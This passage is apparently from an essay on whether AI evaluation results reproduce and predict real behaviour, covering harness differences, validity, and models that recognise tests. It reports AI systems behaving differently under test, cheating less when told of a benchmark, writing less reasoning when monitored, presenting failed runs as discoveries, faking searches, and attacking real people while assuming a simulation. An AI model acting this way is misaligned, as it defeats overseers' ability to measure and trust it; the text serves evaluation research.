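Reading the transcripts also exposed faults in the tasks. The instructions for one exercise named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was actually called "encrypt.py", which caused four of one model's ten attempts to fail. In another exercise, both models failed every time, probably because the test environment could not download a file that opened normally in a web browser. Another laboratory with the same files and environment would have reproduced both faults along with the score.

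Institutes in Singapore and South Korea later ran a test closer to the case of two laboratories each using its own harness. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, gave three models 12 everyday tasks, such as welcoming new employees or processing refunds, in which a careless agent might reveal private information. The institutes used the same tasks, models, judge and marking criteria, and ran each task ten times with each model.

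Each institute built its own harness. Singapore used simulated tools, while Korea connected some of its tools to live services. Another model played the user, and in Korea's harness the agent had to call a special tool to speak to it. The institutes also had different rules for stopping runs that went on too long. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent met every criterion for correctness and safety.

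| Tasks designed by | Model | Singapore's harness | Korea's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| Singapore | B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| Singapore | C | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| Korea | A | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| Korea | B | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| Korea | C | 19.2% | 18.3% |

Five of the six pairs in the table differ by less than five points. This is more encouraging than the interpretation of Baek and colleagues, who take the differences as a sign of how difficult it is to reproduce results with independently built harnesses. Singapore also left out 17 runs of the Korean tasks that reached its limit. Counting those runs as failures would bring all three pairs for those tasks to within two points.

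The exception is Model B on Singapore's tasks, where it succeeded in 35 of 60 runs under one harness and 21 of 60 under the other. If the harness made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance at most about 1% of the time. But this is the largest of six gaps, and the probability of at least one this large is up to about 6%. The harness is still the most likely cause, though the evidence is much weaker than for a 15-point gap on 500 questions. Nearly all of Model B's runs on these tasks were fully safe under both harnesses, so the gap comes from how often it completed the tasks correctly.

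Similar combined scores can also hide differences in their components. On the Korean tasks, Model C met 90% of the correctness criteria under Singapore's harness and 74% under Korea's, although its combined scores were less than a point apart. Because the institutes used the same judge, any systematic error in its judgments would have affected both sets of results. In another part of the July 2025 exercise, the verdicts of two judge models differed from those of human markers on 15% to 41% of the tasks, depending on the judge and the language.

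NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026) recommends that evaluators mark every model's answers in the same way, but lets them vary the prompts when they want to find out the most each model can do. This is sensible as long as readers know which kind of comparison they are reading. Evaluators should also refine their prompts on one set of questions and report the score on another, run each question several times, and state the uncertainty in the result.

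To catch a badly configured service, NAAIMES also suggests making a small trial run, comparing the result with the developer's published score, and investigating any large discrepancy. This can expose real faults, but it resembles the experimenter's regress because an evaluator who looks for mistakes only when the scores differ will tend to confirm the developer's score whether or not it was right. The evaluator can reduce this risk by calibrating the set-up on a different model whose score several laboratories have already reproduced.

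### What a stranger would need

NAAIMES asks evaluators to record most of what someone else would need to repeat a test, and the disagreements above suggest the rest. A minimum record would contain:

- the exact version of the model, the date of the test, and the company or software that ran the model
- the questions and answer key or, for a secret test, a version number that its keeper can match to them
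- the exact version of the harness's code, with the full text of every prompt
- the temperature and other sampling settings, the reasoning effort, the tools, the limits on length and steps, and the number of attempts
- the scoring rule, including the judge model, its settings and its instructions if there is one
- the number of runs, the spread of their scores, and any runs the evaluator left out, with the reason
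- a complete log of every input, reply and mark

Almost all of this information is already on the evaluator's computer when the test ends, so recording it takes little extra work. Publishing it can be a problem if the test is secret, because a public log reveals the questions, and later systems may be trained on them. In that case the evaluator can publish the settings and show the log privately to whoever is checking the result.

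Boyle's rules for reporting experiments, which called for describing the circumstances in detail and admitting failures, had much the same purpose. But he and Huygens could send others only a description of a procedure that took practice to follow. Someone evaluating an AI system can share the test harness itself, which others can run without comparable practice.

Anyone with the log can also mark all 500 replies again, whereas Boyle's readers could picture the mercury falling but could not measure it themselves. Re-marking is possible even after the developer has withdrawn the model, but it checks only the marking, not whether the replies came from the model named in the record. The log also preserves details that nobody was looking for, such as the wrong file name in the hacking exercise, while Boyle could report only what he had noticed.

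Some test conditions will still go unreported, because a company that runs a model for thousands of customers does not normally tell an evaluator which machines handled a question or how many other requests they were processing at the time. But if the evaluator repeats the test on different days and publishes the spread of scores, other laboratories can allow for the usual effect of these conditions without knowing what they were.

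## From a repeated result to a prediction

The argument's fourth premise is that a repeated result supports predictions about new cases. A school that has a complete log of how a model answered 500 mathematics problems still needs such predictions, because its pupils will ask other questions. In *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024), Burden argues that prediction is central to all evaluation, because anyone who judges a system fit for use expects it to perform acceptably later.

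*Validity* is the degree to which a score supports the claim drawn from it, so the same score can be valid for one claim and not for another. "The model got 350 of these 500 problems right" is an observation that people can check by counting. "The model is good at algebra" attributes a *construct* to the model, which is a property that evaluators infer from behaviour because they can't observe it directly. This claim has *construct validity* if the test measures skill at algebra, but not if the model had recalled published solutions. "The model will answer our pupils correctly" depends on *external validity*, which is whether the result holds outside the test. A model that is good at algebra might still give a wrong answer when a 12-year-old leaves out half the question.

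A model that only recalls solutions could serve the school well as long as its pupils copy their questions from old textbooks. Until the school bought new books, the test would correctly predict how well the model worked there, even though it didn't measure skill at algebra.

Examiners of people can rely on long experience of which abilities go together. A person who beat the world chess champion would surely beat a beginner. Burden asks what we should make of a chess program that could defeat the champion but lose to an amateur. We cannot rule out this pattern in a new kind of system just because it would be absurd in a person.

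### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

Doctors have long used trials to predict whether a treatment will work without knowing how it works. They prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and they have used lithium as a mood stabiliser for decades although researchers still cannot explain its effect. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, uses this history to defend AI systems that nobody can explain. He argues that medicine knows too little about the causes of disease for doctors to insist on explanations, and that findings from "rigorous empirical testing are frequently more reliable" than theories about why a treatment should work (quoted in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*). If so, a hospital that rejected an accurate system because it was opaque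 would be holding it to a standard that many ordinary treatments fail, and could harm patients.

A trial of heart drugs around 1990 supports London's warning about trusting explanations. Heart attack survivors with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, so doctors gave them drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested two of these drugs against a placebo. The drugs did suppress the irregular beats, but 63 of the 755 patients who took them died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took the placebo.

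Critics of London reply that drug trials are a poor guide to AI. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity* reports the objection that a drug's effect usually carries over from the trial to ordinary patients, while a machine learning model can do much worse at another hospital in the same city. Human bodies are alike in many ways, but a model may depend on one hospital's scanners or record-keeping. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* adds that hospitals let only specialists operate X-ray machines, because someone has to understand the device well enough to control how it can fail. The second objection is weaker, since an operator can learn about many of those failures by testing the machine.

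Rich Caruana and colleagues describe a harder case in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). In the 1990s, researchers trained several programs on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die. One program learned that asthma lowered the risk. This was true in the records, because hospitals tended to send pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment saved many of them. Any laboratory with the same records could have reproduced the finding, and it would have held for new patients as long as hospitals kept treating them the same way. But if a hospital had used the program to decide who could safely go home, patients with asthma would have lost the care that lowered their risk, and the prediction would no longer have held.

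London's position still holds in this example if the program is tested through a trial of decisions made with its help, and not only by comparing its predictions with old records. Doctors tested aspirin and lithium in a similar way, by giving them to patients.

People can sometimes check a system's output instead of relying on a prediction. *From benchmark accuracy to pharmacological credibility* recounts how a deep learning model picked out halicin as a possible antibiotic without offering much explanation. Researchers then tested halicin on several kinds of bacteria and in infected mice. After that, it hardly mattered how often the model's other suggestions were right. A school, however, cannot have a teacher check every answer before a pupil reads it, so it needs the fourth premise.

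### Does a causal claim need a mechanism?

The philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences* (2007) that establishing a causal claim in medicine normally takes both evidence that the cause makes a difference to the effect and evidence that some mechanism links the two, so trials and statistics are not normally enough. This view is now called the Russo–Williamson thesis. Both kinds of evidence are needed because a correlation may come from a third factor, as it did with asthma, and a plausible mechanism may have no overall effect if another mechanism cancels it out.

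Supporters of the thesis cite Ignaz Semmelweis, who in 1847 had doctors at a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands in chlorinated lime after dissecting corpses. The death rate among mothers fell from about 11% in 1846 to about 1% in 1848. Many doctors were unconvinced, partly because Semmelweis could offer no mechanism they found credible. The case is good evidence that doctors have wanted mechanisms, but a poor argument for waiting for one, because mothers elsewhere died while doctors waited.

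Defenders of randomised trials object that random allocation already deals with third factors, which makes the second requirement unnecessary. Phyllis Illari replies in *Mechanistic Evidence* (2011) that the two requirements concern what the evidence is evidence *of*, not how researchers obtained it. A good trial can therefore support both, because it can give reason to think that some mechanism exists even if nobody can describe it. On this reading, the thesis is compatible with the use of aspirin before anyone could explain how it worked, but it also requires much less than an explanation.

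Knowledge of mechanisms helps most when people want to apply a result somewhere new. In *Across the Boundaries* (2008), Daniel Steel calls the difficulty of doing this the *extrapolator's circle*. To know that a result from rats applies to people, researchers must know that people are like rats in the relevant respects, but if they already knew that much about people, they might not need the rat study. Steel proposes comparing only the steps in the mechanism where the two species are likely to differ. For example, aflatoxin, a poison from mould, readily causes liver cancer in rats but not in mice. Toxicologists could compare how the three species process it, and people resemble rats at the relevant steps. Partial knowledge of a language model could help in the same way. If interpretability researchers found that a model used different internal processes for pupils' questions and the benchmark's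 problems, the school would have a reason to distrust the score, even without a complete account of either process.

### Trust in a process that nobody can follow

Scientists who rely on computer simulations face a related problem, because a simulation may involve far more steps than a person could check in a lifetime. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, propose *computational reliabilism*, which adapts Goldman's general theory of justified belief. A researcher is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is a reliable process, meaning one that tends to give far more true results than false ones. Nobody has to follow the steps, but the researcher does need reasons for considering the process reliable. Durán and Formanek name four sources of such reasons:

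- *Verification and validation.* Verification checks that the program correctly solves its mathematical model, and validation compares its results with measurements of the real world.
- *Robustness analysis.* Researchers see whether models built in different ways give the same result.
- *A record of successes and failures* with the same kind of method.
- *Expert knowledge*, which they consider rather weak on its own.

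Durán and Formanek expect much of this to extend to other uses of computers. Language models, however, lack verification, which is part of the strongest source. A programmer can check a weather simulation against the equations it is supposed to solve, but no equation specifies the right answer to a pupil's question. Checking that the arithmetic ran correctly does not establish that the answer is right. Validation is still possible. Robustness analysis is weaker than it looks because models from different companies often make the same mistakes, and a record of success goes out of date when the developer replaces the model.

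The theory itself faces two objections. The first is that the checks must also be reliable, and so must the methods for checking them. Durán and Formanek accept this and admit that they cannot say where the chain ends. The second is the *generality problem*, which Earl Conee and Richard Feldman pressed against Goldman's theory in 1998. Any event belongs to many kinds of process, each with its own success rate. Suppose a model is right about 95% of textbook exercises, 70% of competition problems and 40% of questions with missing information. When it answers a pupil's vague question about a textbook exercise, the theory does not determine which percentage applies. In practice the school can use the narrowest category for which it has enough results, but it still has to judge which differences between questions matter.

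### Two systems with the same record

However long the record of a system's behaviour, a different system could have produced the same record and would behave differently on an untried case. Let *F* be the system under test, and let the record contain its outputs for the inputs *x*₁ to *xₙ*. Choose any other input, *x*\*, and let *G* be a system that behaves the same as *F* on every input except *x*\*. Both systems would produce the same record, so we cannot tell from the record which of them produced it. The proof also works for systems that behave partly at random, if *G* has the same output probabilities as *F* on every input except *x*\*.

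Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, prove a version for AI agents that analyse scientific data. Their record is a single run, including all the code the agent wrote, every result it got back and its final answer. Any such run could have come from either of two agents that behave identically on this dataset but would respond differently if the data changed. A judge who sees only that run therefore cannot determine whether the answer depended on the data.

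As an objection to prediction in general, the argument would also rule out predictions we reasonably accept, such as that mercury will behave as it did for Boyle or that aspirin will keep working. It shows only that *G* is possible, not that it is likely. Nobody can suggest why *G* would be true of aspirin, but there is often an obvious reason it might be true of a model, since a model that had memorised the answers would produce the same record as one that had worked them out.

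Random sampling limits how much *G* can matter. If *F* and *G* gave different answers to 1% of the questions in a large pool, a random sample of 500 would have less than a 1% chance of missing every difference. If they differed on one question in a million, the test would almost certainly miss it, but nearly everyone who used the system on questions from the same pool would miss it too. The danger comes from questions outside the pool, where *F* and *G* could differ on everything.

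### Changing the evidence

Evaluators can distinguish between two likely explanations of a record by changing something for which the explanations lead to different predictions, as Pfungst did with the horse. Zhang and Li did this with questions about single-cell data, which record how active each gene is in individual cells. For each question, they made one version of the data with the evidence intact, one with it removed, for instance by deleting the relevant gene, and one with it reversed so that a different answer became correct. They chose in advance a statistic that determined the right answer, then recalculated it for every version.

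Agents running on Anthropic's Claude models answered 95% of the 18 questions correctly with the original data, but also 83% with no data. In just 41% of cases, an agent answered correctly, reacted when the evidence was removed, and followed the evidence when it was reversed. One agent noticed that the gene PECAM1 was missing from the data, still chose it as "the only option left", and received full marks on the benchmark. When Zhang and Li hid the gene names on ten tasks, the share of runs that followed the reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. This suggests that the agents could analyse the data but often relied on what they already knew instead.

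The 41% comes from a strict measure. An agent that answers by ruling out every other option has in some sense used the data, but it fails if it keeps its answer after the evidence is removed and doesn't say that the data cannot support one. The sample of eighteen questions is also small. But these limits do not explain the effect of hiding the names, which removed a cue to prior knowledge without changing the evidence.

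An intervention adds cases to the record, so the argument about *F* and *G* still applies to whatever nobody has changed. Evaluators also need to know the right response to each change. Zhang and Li found only 22 of the benchmark's 193 questions that they could settle by computing a statistic from the supplied data, and they dropped four of those because the data did not support the benchmark's own answer. The edits can leave traces too. During development, one agent found an old file name inside a compressed file and worked out that the data had been swapped, so the researchers had to rewrite every file in a uniform format.

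### No failures in 3,000 trials

Safety claims often rest on testers looking for a failure and not finding it. Suppose a model gives no dangerous answers in 3,000 trials. As with the auditors who found all 20 planted traits, a perfect record only sets an upper limit on the failure rate. A model that failed 0.1% of the time would have about a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 trials (0.999³⁰⁰⁰), so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. A model at that limit would fail about 1,000 times in a million uses, and a popular model may answer a million questions in minutes. To lower the limit to one failure in a million, the testers would need about three million trials without a failure.

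The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If the testers wrote 100 requests and reworded each one 30 times, and the model treated all 30 versions alike, they would have only 100 independent trials. The limit would then be about 3%, or 30,000 failures in a million uses.

The bound also assumes that use resembles the test, and more trials of the same kind cannot correct for a difference between the two. Suppose 1% of real requests are of a kind the testers never thought of, and the model fails on 5% of them. Those requests alone would cause 500 failures in a million uses, even if the model had passed three million trials of the other kinds. People trying to get a dangerous answer do not choose their requests at random, and they repeat whatever works. A model that recognises tests may also behave differently during them, in which case the bound applies only to its behaviour under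 test.

### A tie on the index and a gap at work

The research group Epoch AI compared models on a benchmark index and on its own staff's work. Its Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number, giving more weight to success on harder ones. Epoch AI estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the results of models that have taken several of them. Staff also gave models some of their own regular tasks, such as planning research and designing graphics, and marked the output by hand against the standard they expect of an employee.

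In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were almost level at the top of the index. But Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Fable averaged 82% on the work tasks and Astra 65%. None of the six models in the comparison met the employee standard.

Work can meet most of a task's criteria and still be unusable. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that a score of 65% means the output met 65% of the criteria for a task, and that Epoch would have rejected or revised such work from a person. In one pilot experiment, an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned nothing, then presented those failures as a discovery about the models it was testing. A marker could still give credit for most of that report.

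The 17-point gap comes from a small set of tasks at one organisation, so another employer might find a smaller gap or the opposite order. The gap also does not show that the index is wrong. An index can distinguish this year's models from those of three years ago and still be a poor guide to which of two leading models is better at a particular job. The tie on the index therefore does not support the conclusion that the two models would be equally useful to an employer.

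### Borrowing from the social sciences

Social scientists have for decades measured things that nobody can observe directly, such as ideology and democracy. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI evaluators adopt their methods. Evaluators would narrow the broad idea they want to measure to an explicit definition, build instruments to fit that definition, and then take measurements. To measure text that demeans social groups, for example, they might define it by particular patterns, such as comparing a group to animals or to a disease, and then train people to count these patterns. Wallach and colleagues complain that benchmark makers often skip the definition and go straight to the instrument. People who disagree about the result then cannot tell whether they disagree about the definition or about the counting.

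They also list seven kinds of evidence about validity. Applied to the 500 mathematics problems, these lead to questions such as the following.

| Kind of validity | A question about the mathematics score |
|---|---|
| Face | Do the problems look like algebra to a mathematics teacher? |
| Content | Do they cover the main parts of algebra, and does the total weight them sensibly? |
| Convergent | Do the same models do well on other algebra tests that people have already validated? |
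| Discriminant | Is the score independent of things that have nothing to do with algebra? |
| Hypothesis | Do the scores fit what people already know, for example that extra steps make a problem harder? |
| Predictive | Do pupils get more correct answers from models with higher scores? |
| Consequential | What happens when schools and developers start to rely on the score? |

Existing tests have failed some of these checks. Wallach and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Razeghi and colleagues that models did better on arithmetic when the numbers were common in their training data. How common a number is should make no difference to someone who can do arithmetic.

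*Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) draws on the history of drugs, cars and thermometers, and puts more emphasis on what happens after release. Reports from doctors and patients helped reveal that a COVID-19 vaccine could cause inflammation of the heart muscle, mostly in young males, and health authorities changed their dosage advice for that group. Similar monitoring of AI could help evaluators correct their tests. If users often misunderstood working code that a model wrote, evaluators could begin testing whether its code was easy to read. Monitoring is also the most direct way to find failures on requests that testers never thought of, but it finds them only after somebody has encountered them.

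### How much theory validation needs

Validation seems to require a theory that AI researchers lack. Weidinger and colleagues say that sciences have theories about what they study, and Wallach and colleagues place the step from a broad idea to a definition "at a theoretical level". Burden adds that a construct is legitimate only to the extent that the theory behind it is justified. A sceptic may conclude that, without a settled theory of language models, nobody can validate a test of them.

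Validating the mathematics score mostly requires theory about algebra and teaching, not about the model's weights. Teachers know which topics belong to algebra and which mistakes matter, and the laboratory that credits the model with general methods can accept their judgement as readily as the one that suspects recombination. Comparing a test with already validated tests raises the question of how people validated the first one. Thermometer makers had the same problem and made progress by assuming very little at each stage.

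The objection is much stronger for constructs such as honesty or a hidden objective, whose definitions include a cause inside the system. It also applies to some extent to predictive validity. Even if last year's models that scored higher also tutored better, the school still needs a reason to expect the same of a model trained differently. It could get that reason in advance only from some understanding of how training shapes behaviour.

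The fourth premise therefore holds for new cases drawn from the same source as the test, as long as the system stays the same. For anything else, people need separate evidence that the result carries over. The school can get that evidence without deciding what algebra is or whether the model understands it. Teachers could randomly select 300 questions that pupils asked last term, put them to the model and mark the answers. If 270 were right, they could expect the model to answer about 90% of similar questions correctly, give or take 3.4 percentage points. They would have to repeat this when the developer changed the model, or once pupils had got used to the tutor and begun to ask it different things.

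## Systems that can tell they are being tested

The argument's fifth premise is that a system behaves the same whether or not somebody is testing it. Nobody doubted this about Boyle's mercury, and even Clever Hans reacted to people's head movements, not to the fact that they were testing him. But a language model receives a test as text, and that text often differs from what ordinary users write. If the model's behaviour depends on that difference, every laboratory can reproduce a score that poorly predicts how the model behaves outside the test.

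*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is or may be under test. A model has it if something in its processing distinguishes tests from ordinary use, even without conscious thought.

### Recognising, saying and acting differently

A model that recognises a test may not mention it, and one that does mention it may behave no differently. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models before release, measured recognition and mentions separately in two Claude models. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites its figures. When testers asked after an interaction, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests as tests and the later Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But the rate of unprompted mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so counting only mentions would have made the newer model seem less aware.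 Asking is also imperfect, because the question may make the model notice something it had missed.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found a similar gap in six open-weight models. They built a simple classifier, called a *probe*, that reads a model's activations. Given one test prompt and one ordinary prompt, the probe picked out the test more than 70% of the time in every model, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's replies contained no sign of awareness, and the probe's reading for a prompt barely predicted whether the model would mention a test.

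A model that seems to recognise a test may be reacting to its layout. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) had 37 open-weight models sort transcripts into tests and ordinary use. The best model scored 71%, compared with 82% for people on the same measure. On prompts whose exam-like format no longer matched their purpose, the best score fell to 62% and several models did no better than chance. This matters less for the fifth premise than it seems to, because a model that becomes more careful whenever it sees a multiple-choice question will mislead testers even if it cannot tell a test from a pupil's homework.

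The premise concerns only behaviour, so a model that recognised every test but behaved as usual would satisfy it. cheema (2026) calls this property *evaluation invariance* in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

### Volunteers, kitchens and diesel cars

Psychologists use the word *reactivity* for changes in people's behaviour caused by knowing that they are being studied. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) compares evaluation awareness with two forms of reactivity. The first, the Hawthorne effect, is named after a factory near Chicago where workers in the 1920s supposedly produced more because researchers were paying attention to them, though later analyses found the original evidence weak. The second comes from what the psychiatrist Martin Orne called *demand characteristics*,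 the cues from which volunteers guess what an experiment is about. They may then act as they think the experimenter wants. This is the closer comparison, because it depends on what people think the test is for as well as on their knowing they are being tested. It does not explain a model's motives, since nobody knows whether a model has anything like a volunteer's wish to be helpful or to look good.

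When a model can tell it is being tested, its results are better evidence of what it can do than of what it usually does. Recognising a mathematics benchmark does not by itself help a model solve the problems, so a high score still shows ability, provided the model has not memorised the answers. A low rate of misbehaviour is weaker evidence, because it is supposed to describe how the model usually behaves. Similarly, a restaurant that cleans its kitchen before a scheduled inspection shows that its staff know how to clean, but not that they usually do. Inspectors can arrive unannounced, but a model may recognise an unannounced test from its wording.

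Volkswagen's diesel cars are the closest engineering example. Regulators tested cars on rollers, following a published schedule of speeds. Volkswagen's software detected the test conditions and ran the full emission controls only then. Any laboratory that repeated the roller test would have got the same clean result. Researchers at West Virginia University drove cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments, and in 2014 they reported that two Volkswagens emitted five to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. They did not know the cause, but the discrepancy was a matter of fact in Boyle's sense more than a year before the company admitted to the software.

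Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote the rule that detected emissions tests, and investigators could later find it in the code. Training could make a language model behave differently in tests than in ordinary use without anyone intending it, and investigators could not trace that difference to a line of code.

### What the 96% figure means

In December 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96% of cases. This figure does not show that the model's behaviour changed. It also does not show that the model was sure it was being tested, because considering a possibility is weaker than believing it. If the model raised the possibility just as often with ordinary users, it would not be distinguishing evaluations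 from ordinary use.

A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), adds that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew a program was monitoring them. A model's comments about tests may therefore depend on who seems to be reading them.

The figure matters because of what would follow if behaviour did depend on recognition. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 5% of ordinary cases and never when it recognises a test, and that it recognises 96% of tests. Testers see the misbehaviour only in the 4% of tests that it mistakes for ordinary use, and only in 5% of those:

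0.04 × 5% = 0.2%

A model that behaves better when it recognises a test could fail once in 500 tests but once in 20 uses outside testing. A team that ran 500 tests would then have a 37% chance of seeing no failures. More generally, if the model recognises a share *r* of tests, and misbehaves at rate *a* in those and rate *b* in the rest, the observed rate is *ra* + (1 − *r*)*b*.

Testers cannot recover the true rate simply by dividing by 0.04. An observed 0.2% would correspond to 20% in ordinary use if the model actually recognised 99% of tests, and to 2% if it recognised 90%. If recognition made no difference to its behaviour, the true rate would be 0.2%. The test results alone are consistent with all of these rates. This is the problem of the two systems with the same record, in a form that gives testers a practical reason to worry.

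Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator would not issue an alignment assessment of one frontier model because the model's outputs mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

### Raising and lowering awareness

The simplest way to find out whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is to tell the model that it is in one. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind, using a task that tempts models to cheat. Adding one line, stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, while the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative, but the size of the drop in Fable 5.2 makes it hard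 to dismiss.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, reached a different result at OpenAI. They studied how six models, working as agents on long tasks, responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles. Telling an agent that it was under evaluation made no significant difference, but describing the evaluation's purpose did. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the success rate substantially in opposite directions, as Orne's account of volunteers would predict. The announcement alone may have had no significant effect simply because the agents had already recognised the test.

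All six models also did worse in the evaluations than in comparable situations in real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was about. The situations may not have been equally hard, but the result is a reason not to assume that models always behave better under test. Lowering these scores to account for failures hidden during testing would have moved them further from the models' performance in real use.

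Nayan and colleagues gave 35 open-weight models the same harmful requests with several framings. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the answer, and to 12.2% when it said that the situation was real. If the models were cautious only when tested, saying that the situation was real should have made them less cautious. Perhaps any remark that draws attention to the stakes makes these models more cautious, whether or not it mentions a test. Only 21 of the 140 combinations of model and framing showed a statistically significant effect.

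Other experiments alter the model's processing or written reasoning instead of its instructions. *Steering* adds a pattern to a model's activations, or subtracts one, as the model runs. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from talk of tests made it misbehave more in some scenarios designed to tempt it. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that steering three open-weight models had effects that differed between models in size and direction. Donnelly and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues, who added or removed statements of awareness in the reasoning of open-weight models and found at most small effects on the answers.

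Some models therefore do behave differently in some situations that look like tests, but the size and even the direction of the effect vary. Each developer has to measure it for each new model, and cheema complains that Anthropic's published assessment of Mythos 5.2 contains hardly any such measurement. In 43% of the transcripts from one set of audits, and 36% for Opus 5.5, a judge model decided that the internal evidence connected awareness of a test to something the model chose to do. This is closer to the fifth premise than the 96% is, because it concerns choices, but according to cheema the assessment contains little or nothing about whether awareness of a test made those choices better or worse.

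A model's belief that it is being tested also does not excuse a failure. During a UK AISI test of hacking ability in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. A model that can mistake real people for simulated ones may act on the same mistake after release. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning treats the setting as a simulation.

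### More realistic tests

If a model cannot tell a test from ordinary use, it cannot treat the two differently. Most existing tests are easy to identify. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, showed complete transcripts to a separate copy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and asked whether each was a test. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the runs in each of six groups of standard evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The cues were often crude, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py".

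Williams and colleagues built their alternative from real conversations with an earlier model, with identifying details removed. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had the new model write the next reply. The detector classed 5.12% of the resulting conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real use.

They also compared the method's forecasts with what happened after OpenAI released several models in the GPT-5 series. In 13 cases, the frequency of some kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them, compared with seven for a set of prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was not clearly more accurate than assuming no change from the previous model, which was a good guess for many behaviours. Its worst error for GPT-5.4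 was in how often the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and the real software, which engineers can reduce.

The method assumes that the next model's users will resemble the last one's. Agents are harder to simulate than conversations, because the simulation must also imitate every file and service they touch. The method also assumes that whoever certifies a test as realistic can spot tests at least as well as the model that will take it. If a newer model can use cues that GPT-5.2 missed, a detection rate of 5% is not reassuring. Models' ability to spot tests can grow quickly. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that a Singapore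 laboratory found Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

### Evidence from actual use

The researchers who tested the Volkswagens drove them on real roads, so they did not need a more realistic simulation. Similarly, a developer can apply the marking rules from its tests to real conversations after release and compare how often a behaviour occurs in each. If the rates match, the fifth premise has direct support for that behaviour, whether or not the model recognises the tests. If they differ, the test was unrepresentative in some way, but the comparison does not show whether recognition was the cause.

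This assumes that the markers can recognize a failure, that the model does not mistake ordinary use for a test, and that the failures are tolerable. A car that pollutes during a road trial does limited damage, but nobody should wait for a model to fail catastrophically in order to count the failure.

Detecting rare behaviours takes a great deal of data, but even millions of conversations about recipes and homework without a failure would not show what a model would do with control of a power station. Testers have to invent scenarios for such situations, and a model is likely to recognise an invented scenario as a test.

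### Reading the model's internal states

The remaining approach is to leave the test unchanged and look inside the model for signs that it recognises the test. Testers could then set aside the results from recognised tests, or suppress the recognition and see what the model does. Both require researchers to correctly identify which internal signal shows recognition.

Donnelly and colleagues tested this assumption by calibration. They trained an open-weight model to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised a test, and not to mention tests in its reasoning. This largely worked. On a set of harmful requests, the sign appeared in 5.0% of answers normally and in 94.3% when the instructions said that the model was under evaluation. The researchers then tried three kinds of interpretability method, including ten probes, without giving them any information about the sign's meaning.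 None reliably predicted from the activations whether the sign would appear. The methods may have been at a disadvantage because they were fitted to the model before its extra training, but the task was otherwise easy because the model relied on conspicuous cues.

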